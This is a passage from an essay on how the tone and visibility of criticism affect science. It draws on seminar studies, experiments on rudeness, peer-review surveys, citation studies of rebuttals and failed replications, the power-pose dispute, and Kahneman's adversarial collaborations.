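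Some true criticisms also offend however carefully the critic phrases them, such as telling people that they invented their measurements or that ten years of their work depend on a mistake. Judging criticism by whether it hurts the author would exclude the most important corrections. *Reasonable Hostility* (Tracy, 2011) discusses a norm under which angry public criticism can be reasonable. Tracy first drew the norm from local meetings about schools, and it suits citizens confronting officials better than it suits scholars who disagree about a minor point.

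Readers can also judge how serious a fault is from how bluntly it is described. Suppose a fifth of the faults referees report are fatal to the paper, and referees write "this is wrong" about 90% of the fatal ones and 10% of the others. An editor who reads those words can be 69% sure that the fault is fatal. If a rule about tone makes referees write "I had some concerns" about every fault, the editor can be only 20% sure that any one of them is fatal.

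A critic can speak plainly without contempt, as in "the main theorem is false." Contempt adds the critic's opinion that the author should have known better, but the critic can say that plainly too, for instance by pointing out that the author skipped a standard check. Readers can then assess the claim. Contempt also loses any meaning it had when a critic applies it to everything, just as an objection does when it comes from somebody who always objects.

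Harsh critics may get more credit than they have earned. In an experiment that Teresa Amabile published in 1983, readers thought the writer of a negative book review was more intelligent and competent, but less likeable, than the writer of a positive one. Readers who can't check a criticism may therefore trust it only because it makes the critic seem intelligent.

The main argument against harsh criticism is that its targets may defend themselves instead of listening, think less clearly, or leave. Researchers have measured each of these effects, with very uneven results.

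### What economists do to speakers

Economists interrupt speakers throughout a talk and have a reputation for aggression. In *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars*, Dupas, Handlan and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of seminars, conference presentations and talks by candidates for academic jobs, using human judgment and audio-processing software. Within the same seminar series, audiences interrupted women more than men, after allowing for differences in the speaker, the paper and the audience. They also interrupted women more often in a negative tone or in mid-sentence. According to a summary by the European University Institute (EUI, 2026), women got 10% more questions than men and 44% more questions with a negative tone.

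An earlier version, *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Modestino and colleagues, 2022), describes more fully what coders heard. The 77 coders, mostly graduate students, sat in on 460 talks in 2019 and logged every exchange. They rated the tone only when they thought it warranted a comment, and could give a question more than one label.

| | Regular seminars | Job market talks |
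|---|---|---|
| Questions per talk | 26 | 35 |
| Questions per talk whose tone coders rated | 4 | 3 |
| Share of rated questions: supportive | 87% | 45% |
| Patronising | 8% | 35% |
| Disruptive | 6% | 16% |
| Hostile | 1% | 7% |
| Demeaning | 1% | 5% |

That is about one hostile question per 25 regular seminars and one per five job market talks. The coders' guide defined hostile questions as unnecessarily antagonistic, and added that "hostility is not required to make a scientific point". Criticisms of any tone made up no more than a tenth of the questions, so these seminars were less critical than their reputation suggests. But about one job market talk in five had a particularly disruptive person in the audience.

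Dupas and colleagues found that women received 3.8 more questions per talk than men, or 2.4 more when comparing talks within the same series. The extra questions were mostly suggestions and requests for clarification, and the researchers found no evidence that women received more criticism. Yet women received about half a question more per talk in a patronising, disruptive, demeaning or hostile tone, and three quarters of that excess came from men. Harshness therefore seems to have depended partly on who was presenting, not just on how much criticism they received.

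The coders knew what the study was about, and nearly three quarters of them were women, many of whom probably cared about the result. In 84 seminars with two coders, their question counts agreed closely (a correlation of 0.92), but counting questions is much easier than judging whether a question is patronising.

Seré (2023), in *Don't Stop Me Now*, used software to analyse 1,712 online economics seminars and also found that audiences interrupted women speakers more often and in a more negative tone. The additional interruptions came largely from other women, and women in the audience used the negative tone too. But the program gave anger about 30% of its emotional ratings, as much as happiness, whereas the human coders had hardly ever marked a question as hostile. Although software has no stake in the answer, it may rate speech as angry when people would not consider it hostile.

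Handlan and Sheng (2023), in *Gender and Tone in Recorded Economics Presentations*, applied similar methods to recordings from the 2022 summer conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research. Women received about as many questions and interruptions as men, though slightly longer ones, and other economists were less likely to address them in a positive tone. Marginal Revolution's *Gender and tone in recorded economics presentations* (2023) wryly suggests that some people might stop going to recorded conferences, which is a fair concern about the method. Seré, Handlan and Sheng all co-authored the 2026 paper, so the four studies are less independent than they look.

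#### The European study

For the EUI study, seven doctoral students recorded 72 seminars at the institute's economics department between January and June 2025. Women and men received statistically indistinguishable numbers of questions, in almost the same tone. Only 2.4% of all questions had any negative tone. The researchers conclude that the hostility found in America probably doesn't extend to their department.

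The study is too small to show that men and women are questioned equally. At about 19 questions per seminar, the 2.4% that were negative come to about 34 questions in all. If women gave a third of the talks and received negative questions at a rate 44% higher than men, a study of this size would detect the difference less than one time in five. A 10% gap in the number of questions would be about two per talk, which is also hard to detect when the number varies so much between talks (from 5 to 69 in the American data). The study gives much stronger evidence that negative questions are rare overall.

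Afterwards the researchers surveyed junior members of the department, and 61% said they often observed negative questions. EUI treats this as a sharp gap between perception and reality. But 2.4% of 19 questions per seminar is nearly one negative question every two seminars, so someone who goes to two seminars a week would hear about one a week and might reasonably call that often. The disagreement between the sexes is harder to explain away, since 80% of the women and 33% of the men thought female speakers were more likely to receive patronising questions.

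#### Who stays silent

In the Florence seminars, men asked an average of 15.9 questions per seminar and women 3.5. Men in the audience asked more than twice as many questions per person as women, and the most common number of questions from women in a seminar was zero. The study can't determine why. Dupas and colleagues cite an American Economic Association survey in which 46% of women and 18% of men said they had kept quiet at a conference or seminar to avoid harassment, discrimination or disrespectful treatment.

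This kind of silence affects how many errors are found, as well as fairness. Imagine an audience of 20 men and 10 women, each with a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw and mentioning it. The chance that somebody mentions it is 79%. If 46% of the women and 18% of the men never speak, it falls to 67%. That is the worst case, because people were asked in the survey whether they had ever kept quiet, not whether they always did, and not all of them were avoiding harshness. To make up for the loss, a harsh seminar would have to make the remaining people considerably more willing to speak up, or better at spotting flaws.

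The 2022 paper also looked at rules about when people may speak, which are easier to enforce than rules about tone, in 443 talks at the Bureau's 2019 conference. Saving questions for the end did little to reduce the difference between men and women, partly because audiences were more likely to break the rule when a woman was speaking. Banning questions during the opening minutes seemed to remove the difference, but only 45 talks had such a ban, and the organisers hadn't assigned the formats at random.

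These studies show unequal treatment, and the surveys suggest that it affects who takes part. None of them tracked whether harsher seminars produced more accurate papers.

### Rudeness and clear thinking

Experiments on rudeness come closer to measuring whether people get the right answer. In 2015 Arieh Riskin, Amir Erez and colleagues published a randomised trial with 24 medical teams from neonatal intensive care units in Israel. Each team treated a simulated premature baby whose bowel was becoming dangerously inflamed. A visiting foreign expert, supposedly observing them, spoke to the teams by video. He made neutral remarks to half of them and told the others that he was unimpressed by the quality of medicine in Israel and that staff like those he had watched there wouldn't last a week in his department.

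Three judges who didn't know which teams had heard the rude remarks then scored recordings of the sessions. Teams that had heard them scored 2.6 out of 5 for diagnosis, against 3.2 for the others, and 2.8 against 3.3 for carrying out procedures. They also shared less information and asked for help less often, which seemed to explain much of the difference.

Some later experiments support this. In one from 2019, Daniel Katz and colleagues put about 70 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated operation in which the patient was bleeding unnoticed. Of those working with a polite surgeon, 91% performed at the expected level, compared with 64% of those working with a rude and impatient one. The trainees with the rude surgeon didn't rate their own performance any lower. In another set of experiments, Binyamin Cooper and colleagues found that people who had just experienced rudeness stuck more closely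 to the first hypothesis or number suggested to them. This tendency would make it harder for researchers to reconsider a claim.

In all of these studies, the participants had to perform under pressure within minutes, whereas an author who reads a nasty comment can take time before answering. More importantly, the expert's insults had nothing to do with what the teams were doing. The trial shows that gratuitous contempt impairs people's work, but a harsh comment on a paper may also contain a useful correction. A fair test would give two groups the same correct criticism, one with contempt and one without, and see which group fixed more of its errors.

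Mill and Davis both expect onlookers to gain the most from an argument. In an experiment published in 2014 by Ashley Anderson, Dominique Brossard and colleagues, 1,183 Americans read a blog post about nanoscale silver, a new technology, followed by either civil or insulting comments. The insults did not change how risky people thought the technology was on average, but those who already supported it saw less risk after reading them, and those who didn't saw more. This effect appeared only when the researchers divided readers by their prior views, and such results often fail to replicate. If it is real, hostile threads push onlookers back towards what they already believed, although the purpose of arguing in front of them is to let the arguments decide.

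### Criticism that threatens the person

There is far more evidence about feedback in general. A 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 measured effects from more than 23,000 observations. On average, feedback improved people's later performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Whether the feedback was favourable or unfavourable did not explain this variation. It mattered more whether the feedback directed attention to the task or to the person.

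| Kind of feedback | Average effect on performance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Designed to discourage | −0.14 |
| Not designed to discourage | 0.33 |
| Strong threat to self-esteem | 0.08 |
| Little threat to self-esteem | 0.47 |
| Includes praise | 0.09 |
| No praise | 0.34 |

The figures for praise suggest that kindness alone may not help. Kluger and DeNisi argue that praise, like insult, draws attention to the person and away from the work. So telling authors that a step in their proof fails should help them, but a preface about how talented they are may add nothing. However, the rows compare different experiments, which also differed in other ways, and most of the tasks were much simpler than revising a theory.

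A larger review of feedback in education, by Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie (2020), found a similar average benefit of 0.48 across 435 studies but a smaller share of negative effects, about 17%. That weakens the claim that feedback backfires a third of the time, at least for students. The review still supports the advice to talk about the task, because feedback with more information about the task worked best.

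Robert Baron made the comparison more directly in 1988, giving students either considerate, specific criticism of their work or harsh criticism that was vague, blamed them personally and included threats. The harshly criticised students felt angrier and said they would be more likely to resist or avoid the critic in future. In a second experiment, students who received harsh criticism set themselves lower goals on later tasks and had less confidence in their abilities. Because the harsh criticism was also vaguer, Baron's experiments can't show how much of the damage came from the tone. They are still relevant to criticism that is both vague and harsh, as many internet comments are.

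Research on teams suggests the same, though with less certainty about cause. De Dreu and Weingart's 2003 review found that teams with more conflict performed worse, whether the conflict was about the work or personal. A 2012 meta-analysis by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn covered 116 studies of 8,880 groups. It also linked personal conflict to poor performance, but found almost no relation on average between performance and disagreement about the work. Such disagreement looked more helpful in studies where it was less closely tied to personal conflict. That fits Govier's distinction, though poor performance may also cause teams to quarrel.

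### Harsh peer reviews

Nearly every researcher receives criticism through peer review, usually from anonymous reviewers. In 2019 Nyssa Silbiger and Amber Stubler published a survey of 1,106 scientists in 46 countries, in which 58% said they had received an unprofessional review. Silbiger and Stubler defined this as a review that attacked the author instead of the work, lacked constructive criticism, relied on personal opinion or was cruel. One reviewer had written, "this paper is, simply, manure". Women and scientists from ethnic minorities reported more damage to their confidence and productivity than white men did.

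People who had received a cruel review were presumably more likely to answer such a survey, and the respondents judged the effects on themselves. Travis Gerwing and colleagues avoided both problems in 2020 by reading the reviews. Of 1,491 sets of reviewers' comments, 12% contained at least one unprofessional remark about the authors or their work. This is consistent with the much higher figure of 58%, because if one review in eight is unprofessional, a scientist who has received seven reviews, or about three papers' worth, has a 61% chance of having seen at least one.

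Gerwing and colleagues also found that 41% of the sets contained criticism that was incomplete, inaccurate or unsupported. An author is therefore more than three times as likely to get a poorly argued review as a rude one, and civility rules would not fix most of the poorly argued ones. Civility might also lead reviewers to withhold some true criticisms, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the errors that rude and polite reviewers catch.

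Journals can separate the manner of a criticism from its content in a way most forums can't, because an editor sees each review before the author does. When Daniel Hamilton and colleagues surveyed 322 journal editors in 2020, 91% could name at least one situation in which an editor might properly alter a reviewer's report, and offensive language was an obvious candidate. An editor can delete an insult such as "manure" and keep the list of the paper's faults. This depends on the editor's judgment, though, since an editor could also soften a criticism that was harsh because the paper was hopeless, and the author would never know.

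## Whether published criticism changes what a field believes

Criticism of a published paper only helps if readers act on it. The case for open opposition assumes that they do, and that a field drops a false claim and stops building on it once it sees the error. Many published claims in the social sciences fail when retested. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, and only 55% held up. Most of the retests used samples large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size.

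Researchers who study whether fields correct themselves usually count citations, which are a poor measure of belief because people cite papers they disagree with or have hardly read. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 article on marine life. The article was notorious for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048, but only 11% of the citing papers mentioned the projection. The article could have kept most of its citations even if everyone had stopped believing the projection.

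### Rebuttals and comments

In 2011 Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington followed seven fisheries papers from *Nature* or *Science* that other scientists had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), later papers cited the seven originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times. The originals received 17 times as many citations per article per year as the rebuttals. Only about 5% of the citations to the originals were critical (The Scholarly Kitchen, *Is something fishy going on?*, 2011). Seven papers from one field are too few to generalise from, and some of the rebuttals may have been wrong.

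Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, studied a much larger sample of over 3,000 critical letters, which journals print to dispute an earlier paper. The letters came from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and the American Physical Society's journals. They paired criticised papers with uncriticised ones from the same journal and field, of about the same age, that had about as many citations when the letter appeared. In the three years after the letter, the criticised papers gained citations about as fast as their partners. In the five years after it, their lead authors published about as much as comparable scientists and were cited about as often.

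The letters mostly targeted papers with many citations, where an undetected error does the most harm. But Chen and colleagues excluded every paper that was eventually retracted, so the sample omits any letter that led to a retraction. Also, only 65% of the PNAS letters they checked by hand were criticisms. Both facts make the letters look less effective than they may have been.

In economics, the *American Economic Review* publishes comments on its own papers after sending them to referees, including the criticised author, and often prints a reply. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, looked at all 56 comments the journal published from 2010 to 2020. After a comment came out, the original paper received an average of 74 citations a year and the comment received seven. In 46 of the 56 cases, the original received more citations a year after the comment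 than before it.

Citations might have risen even faster without the comments, and Ankel-Peters and colleagues mostly judged the trends by eye. When they tested 40 of the papers statistically, citation growth had slowed significantly after the comment for 23 of them, though citations declined for only five. The slowdown could be a weak sign of correction, or it could reflect the papers' age.

Some comments deserved to be ignored. Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked the original authors and the commenters whether people who cite the paper should also cite the comment, and the original authors were much less likely to say yes. The researchers also read every exchange themselves, and their judgement was closer to the commenters'. Even the comments they thought everyone should cite received few citations.

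### Failed replications

A failed replication should be harder to dismiss than a critical letter, because somebody has run the experiment again. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers from three large projects that repeated experiments from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. The papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. They were already cited more before the replications, and afterwards the gap narrowed by about 1.2 citations a year, which could easily be due to chance. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 3 citations a year, the gap would have narrowed by only about a fifth.

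The main contrary result comes from Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They studied 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate, against 40 in the earlier study, and used the papers' previous citation trends to estimate how often they would otherwise have been cited. After the failure, the papers received 20.8 citations a year, 14% fewer than the expected 24.1, and the shortfall grew over time.

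But that method can't separate the effect of a failed replication from the effects of other changes in psychology. Most of the failures appeared in the 2010s, when psychologists were becoming suspicious of whole kinds of experiment. A paper could have lost citations because similar studies had failed to replicate, even if nobody had tried to replicate it.

Coupé and Reed (2023), in *Do Replications Make a Difference?*, matched 204 replicated economics studies with unreplicated ones that had similar citation histories. With the closest matches, studies that failed to replicate received more citations than studies with positive or mixed replications. With looser matches, they appeared to receive slightly fewer, but the difference was statistically insignificant.

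The penalty for a failed replication is probably between 0 and 14%, and psychologists may respond slightly more than economists. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler (2026) are working on a better estimate in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, using a database of over 1,000 replications from many fields and a matched control group.

### When a leading proponent dies

Readers may hold on to a claim because they defer to the person who made it. The early deaths of eminent scientists show what a field does without its leading proponent. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with subfields whose leaders survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the subfield. People who had never collaborated with the scientist published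 8.6% more on average, and their new papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many of them were new to the subfield, and they drew on different literature.

Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living leader. In their working paper, they list intellectual, social and resource barriers to entry, and conclude that star scientists keep their position "a bit too long".

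An early death has little to do with whether a scientist's ideas were right, so this is close to a natural experiment. But nobody checked whether the dead scientists' claims were false, and the newcomers may have asked new questions without refuting anything. Heavy citation doesn't show that the new work was better, as the failed replications make clear. The effect is also modest, at about nine extra papers for every hundred that outsiders would have written anyway. Still, it suggests that deference keeps some researchers out of a field, and studies of published criticism can't count the criticism those researchers never wrote.

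Deference is harder to detect in published criticism. Chen and colleagues found no consistent sign that letter writers spared authors at prestigious universities, and in two of the journals senior first authors were more likely to receive a letter. The economists who wrote comments were typically nine years past their doctorates, compared with 15 years for the authors they criticised.

A critic's standing may affect how many people listen. In 15 of the economics exchanges, the commenters outranked the original authors on at least one measure of standing, and those comments received 22% as many citations as the papers they criticised, compared with 14% across all the exchanges. However, the percentage may also be higher because papers by less eminent authors had fewer citations.

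### The power pose

In psychology, hardly anyone could have missed the criticism of power posing. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that, among 42 participants, those who had held expansive "power poses" for two minutes had more testosterone, less of the stress hormone cortisol and a greater willingness to gamble than those who had held cramped ones. Cuddy's 2012 TED talk about the idea became one of the most watched TED talks.

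In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 200 people. Those who had held expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and gambling choices were no different. Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn then analysed 33 studies that the original team had cited in support. The results looked like what researchers would get if posing did nothing and they published only their successes.

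In September 2016 Carney, the original paper's first author, said, "I do not believe that 'power pose' effects are real." She explained that the team had tested people in batches and checked the results along the way, which makes a chance finding more likely. Cuddy still defended part of the claim. In 2018 she and two colleagues published an analysis of 55 studies, which found strong evidence that posture changes how powerful people say they feel.

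The statistical criticism, which required no knowledge of Cuddy herself, left no good reason to believe the claim about hormones and very little to believe the one about gambling. The claim about feelings survived, though some participants may have been telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear.

#### Fiske's complaint and Gelman's reply

The same month, a draft magazine column by Susan Fiske began to circulate. Fiske was a Princeton psychologist, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, and Cuddy's former doctoral adviser. Discover reported that she accused online critics of "methodological terrorism" and of attacking individuals and their careers. She compared the volume of criticism to a denial-of-service attack, as Habryka would nine years later on LessWrong. Fiske wanted people to criticise research mostly in private, through peer review, or at least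 in moderated exchanges with rebuttals.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, replied to Fiske in *What has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016). He thought she was treating published articles as true by default, which he calls the research incumbency rule. He argued that many published articles are plainly wrong and that acceptance by a journal depends so much on luck that it proves little. In 2011, for example, a leading psychology journal published a paper claiming evidence for extrasensory perception. Four trusted referees had read it, but in hindsight it had obvious statistical faults. Gelman also pointed out that Fiske had named no terrorists and described no particular attack, so nobody could check her charges, and that she had made them in a column with no peer review and no space for a rebuttal.

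Other bloggers objected. Yarkoni (2016) denied that psychology had a tone problem, and Error Statistics' *A new front in the statistics wars?* (2016) called the comparison with terrorism reprehensible.

The citation studies provide a better argument against Fiske's proposal than any of these. Critical letters and economics comments are almost exactly the moderated exchanges she recommended, since editors select them and the criticised authors can usually reply, but they had hardly any measurable effect. Informal criticism may do better at identifying faulty papers. *Self-correction of science* reports that retracted or corrected papers are contradicted in journal articles no more often than other papers, but attract more comments on PubPeer, a website where people can criticise research anonymously. Some of those comments may have come after the retraction, though, and nobody has compared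 the effects of blog posts and journal letters in a large sample.

#### What the personal attention added

Gelman also criticised Fiske and Cuddy as sources. He reported errors that Nick Brown had found in a 2005 paper by Cuddy, Michael Norton and Fiske. The paper supported its main claims with t statistics of 5.03 and 11.14, and a value above about 2 usually counts as significant. Brown recalculated them as 1.8 and 3.3, so one of the claims no longer had a significant result behind it. The authors said that correcting the errors didn't change their conclusion. Gelman added that Fiske had been the PNAS editor for several weak papers, including one about "himmicanes", which claimed that hurricanes with female names are deadlier.

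Both points matter to anyone who trusts these researchers' numbers without checking them. But Gelman said he hadn't read most of Fiske's papers, and nobody had chosen the examples by a rule, so the examples don't show how often she was wrong. He also compared her to someone who owns stock in a failing company and wants to talk it up. That is close to Bulverism, though he also argued against her complaint directly.

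Cuddy left her tenure-track job at Harvard in the spring of 2017. That October, Susan Dominus described in the *New York Times Magazine* the toll that years of online criticism and mockery had taken on her. It isn't clear how much the criticism contributed to her departure. Carney kept her post at Berkeley and received praise for her candour, and few people outside the field had heard of Yap. All three had signed the same paper, but Cuddy had given the famous talk and continued to defend the idea. The personal attention seems to have depended much more on those two facts than on who was responsible for the errors.

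Gelman answered Dominus in *Beyond power pose* (2017), writing that people who point out errors are doing the author a favour, and that he is grateful when they point out his. In the earlier post he had also argued that sloppy work damages careers too. For each researcher hurt by criticism, he guessed, there may be three careful young scientists who lost jobs to people with flashier and sloppier results. The number isn't based on data, but the mechanism is plausible. If hiring committees reward exciting findings, a researcher whose false finding goes unchallenged can get a job that would have gone to someone more careful.

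The quarrel made the failure of power posing widely known, even to people who would never read a replication study, and TED put a note on the talk's web page about the dispute over its findings. Most refutations get no such publicity. But it may have owed more to the talk's own fame than to anything critics wrote about Cuddy, and readers would have learned just as much about posture from the same news without the mockery.

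### Why refuted claims survive

In most fields, few of the people who cite a criticised paper mention the criticism.

| Papers that cite | Share that also cite or mention the criticism | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An article criticised by letter in *Nature*, *Science* or PNAS | about 10% | Chen and colleagues |
| An article criticised by letter in a physics journal | about 15% | Chen and colleagues |
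| An economics article with a published comment, in three leading journals | 20% | Ankel-Peters and colleagues |
| The same kind of article, by its own authors | 12% | Ankel-Peters and colleagues |
| A paper that failed to replicate | 12% | Serra-Garcia and Gneezy |

These shares understate how many people knew, because those who heard about the problem and stopped citing the paper aren't in the count. Suppose 100 researchers would have cited a psychology paper if nobody had tried to replicate it. If the 14% decline is right, 86 still cite it after it fails, and about 10 of those mention the failure. So about 24 of the 100 reacted in some way, and 76 cited the paper as if nothing had happened. (The two percentages come from different sets of papers, so this is only a rough estimate.)

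That greatly reduces what readers gain from good critics. In the earlier example, critics discredited 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, which raised the share of remaining claims that were true from 50% to 83%. This assumed that everyone hears of every refutation. A reader who hears of only a quarter of them still believes 400 of the 500 false claims, and only 55% of the claims that reader believes are true.

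#### Too little criticism

Critics write less than they could. In the 1980s more than 10% of the papers in the *American Economic Review* were comments, and now 2–3% are. Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor, thinks that comments count for less in tenure decisions than other publications. Robert Moffitt, another former editor, mentioned the months of argument that follow when the original author replies.

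Sometimes researchers doubt a finding but nobody publishes the doubts. In *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*, a psychologist recalls colleagues discussing a well-known study around 2006, which had reported that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. It felt practically impossible for one scientist to repeat such a study and publish the result, so the psychologist's supervisor suggested that a committee of respected scientists do it. Meanwhile, others kept citing findings that insiders knew not to trust.

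But more criticism of the same kind would not solve the problem, since most of what critics already publish has so little effect.

#### Criticism that readers never see

Chen and colleagues think most people who cite a criticised paper have never come across the letter criticising it. Papers that cite both tend to be the closest in subject to the original, so they probably come from people who know the field. The letters also get far fewer mentions in the news and on social media than the papers they criticise.

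Retractions are the most visible form of correction, and they reduce citations on average. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) found that highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction than other papers do, and that their retractions attract more attention. This is what we would expect if the main obstacle to correction is that people don't hear about retractions.

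But many people miss even retractions. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, randomly divided about 15,900 retracted articles into two groups. In early 2024 they sent nearly 250,000 emails to people who had cited the articles in one group. Of the 15,667 who answered a survey question, 81% said they hadn't known about the retractions.

Timing also matters. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 analysis of 172 papers by one Iranian nutrition researcher, whose work critics had reported to the journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers and attached warnings to 79 more, with little effect on citations. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, and citations to the papers peak after four to five and a half years, so many of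 the citing papers already existed by then. An outside expert doubts that one author's papers are representative. Chen and colleagues found that in three of the journals they studied, papers that received a letter in their first year gained fewer citations than expected, although that may be noise.

#### Readers with no reason to act

Lack of information can't fully explain why researchers cite papers without mentioning published criticism of them. Economists whose papers were criticised knew about the comments, because the journal had asked them to act as referees. Yet they mentioned the comment in only 12% of the later papers in which they cited their original, no more often than other researchers mention a failed replication. Some sincerely thought the comment was wrong, but they also had something to lose by mentioning it, and no journal required them to.

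Psychologists had plenty of warning. Gelman traces the main criticisms of their methods to Paul Meehl in the 1960s, and says that everyone in the field knew who Meehl was but mostly ignored him for decades. In the replication projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used, experts betting on the results could predict fairly well which findings would fail to replicate. Referees and editors with similar expertise had accepted those papers anyway, perhaps because they apply lower standards to interesting results.

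The trial by DeVito and colleagues seems to support this explanation, because the emails made no detectable difference to citations a year later. However, many new citations come from people who have never cited the article before, and they received no email. If a tenth of the next year's citations would have come from people who did receive one, and the emails prevented half of those, citations would fall by only 5%, which the trial might well have missed.

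Published criticism fails to influence most readers, then, because they never see it. The smaller group who see it, including the authors, have no reason to act on it. A shortage of critics matters less than either of these problems. Making criticism more visible should therefore help more than making it more frequent or more severe, though it won't move people who lose nothing by ignoring it.

Several groups are now trying to alert researchers to replications of the work they use. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, describe a database of over 2,100 pairs of original and replication studies, and software that flags replicated papers in a researcher's reference library. The same team has registered a randomised trial, listed in FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, in which researchers who have posted a preprint will hear about replications of the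 studies they cite. These researchers will still be able to change their papers, unlike the people who received emails about retractions.

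## Studies designed by both sides of a dispute

Most published criticism of a study appears once its author has a result to defend. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, and each side writes down beforehand what it expects to find. Both sides believe what they argue, whereas a devil's advocate may not. Supporters hope the method will reduce hostility and the effort spent on replies, because the two sides argue about the design before anyone has seen a result, and mostly in private.

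### The "15 IQ point benefit"

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the method its name. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he recalls an early attempt about 40 years before with Anne Treisman, his wife and fellow psychologist. They had run many experiments together on how people perceive moving objects but disagreed about the role of attention. Kahneman would design a study whose result he thought Treisman could not explain, and she would agree that the result would contradict her theory. When the study came out as he expected, she found a plausible way within minutes to reconcile it with her view. He did the same when she designed a test of his view and he lost.

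Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a person's IQ. Before the result is known, theorists can't easily think of the extra assumption that would make it fit their theory, so they provisionally accept the test. Afterwards they know which conclusion they need and can reason backwards from it. Popper complained about theories rescued in this way, but Kahneman thought people did it in good faith.

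Daniel Kahneman's work with Amos Tversky on errors of judgment attracted critics. He came to call the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder "angry science", in which critics caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare victory. He stopped answering hostile papers, a decision Tversky thought irresponsible. When he disagreed with two friends, Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec, about regret, he proposed a joint experiment instead. Kahneman had claimed that people are more likely to kick themselves over things they did than over things they failed to do, while his friends had found that old people dwell more on what they didn't do. He suspected that these later regrets were wistful, not painful. The experiment showed that neither side had been entirely right, because the regrets are mostly wistful but can be intense.

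### The procedure, and the Linda problem

Kahneman's next collaboration was harder, and it produced the written procedure that others have adapted. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tested two explanations of a famous mistake. People read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she cared about discrimination as a student. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

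Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused the apparent mistake, because it can add two groups together, as in "We invited friends and colleagues". People who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way make no mistake by giving a higher number for it than for bank tellers. He had asked students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted various descriptions. Their average answers were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

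The two sides first establish what they disagree about, which is often narrower than their published quarrel. Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous and that the wording "who are" would remove the mistake. He and Hertwig disagreed about the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which Hertwig expected to remove the mistake and Kahneman expected to leave it in place.

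Both sides then agree on a study and say which results would change their minds, at least to some extent. They also say how they would interpret results they don't expect. An arbiter whom both trust records these commitments, so that nobody can later misremember them, and controls the data. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter here.

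Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. They publish a single article under all their names, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. The procedure also sets deadlines, since "delay is likely to breed discord".

The table shows the average estimates of how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. Each person judged only one of these three descriptions.

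| Description | First experiment: one unrelated group to judge as well | Hertwig's experiment: nothing else to judge | Kahneman's experiment: five other groups to rank and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment went against Hertwig, since "and are" produced the mistake as strongly as "and" did. But "who are" also produced it, which neither man had expected, and a second story, about a man called James, produced no mistake with any wording. In the experiment Hertwig proposed, the mistake vanished with "and are", which completely surprised Kahneman, but it returned in the experiment Kahneman proposed.

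Kahneman and Hertwig each designed an experiment, and each experiment supported its designer's view. Kahneman later concluded that researchers unknowingly favour their theories when they choose what to test, because they are intuitively drawn to experiments likely to support them. If he and Hertwig had worked separately, they might well have published two sound papers with opposite conclusions. By working together, they learned that the results depended on whether people had other groups to compare.

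The joint study narrowed the dispute, but neither man changed sides. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman conceded that people avoid it under some conditions. A later, larger replication by other researchers, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021), did more to settle the dispute. It tested 1,032 people and found the mistake with Linda but not with James. According to FORRT, it found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

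Researchers had used the idea before it was named. An *Erratum* (2001) to the paper acknowledged that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had used a similar method with Edwin Locke in 1988 to resolve a dispute about goal setting.

### The later case for it, and the record

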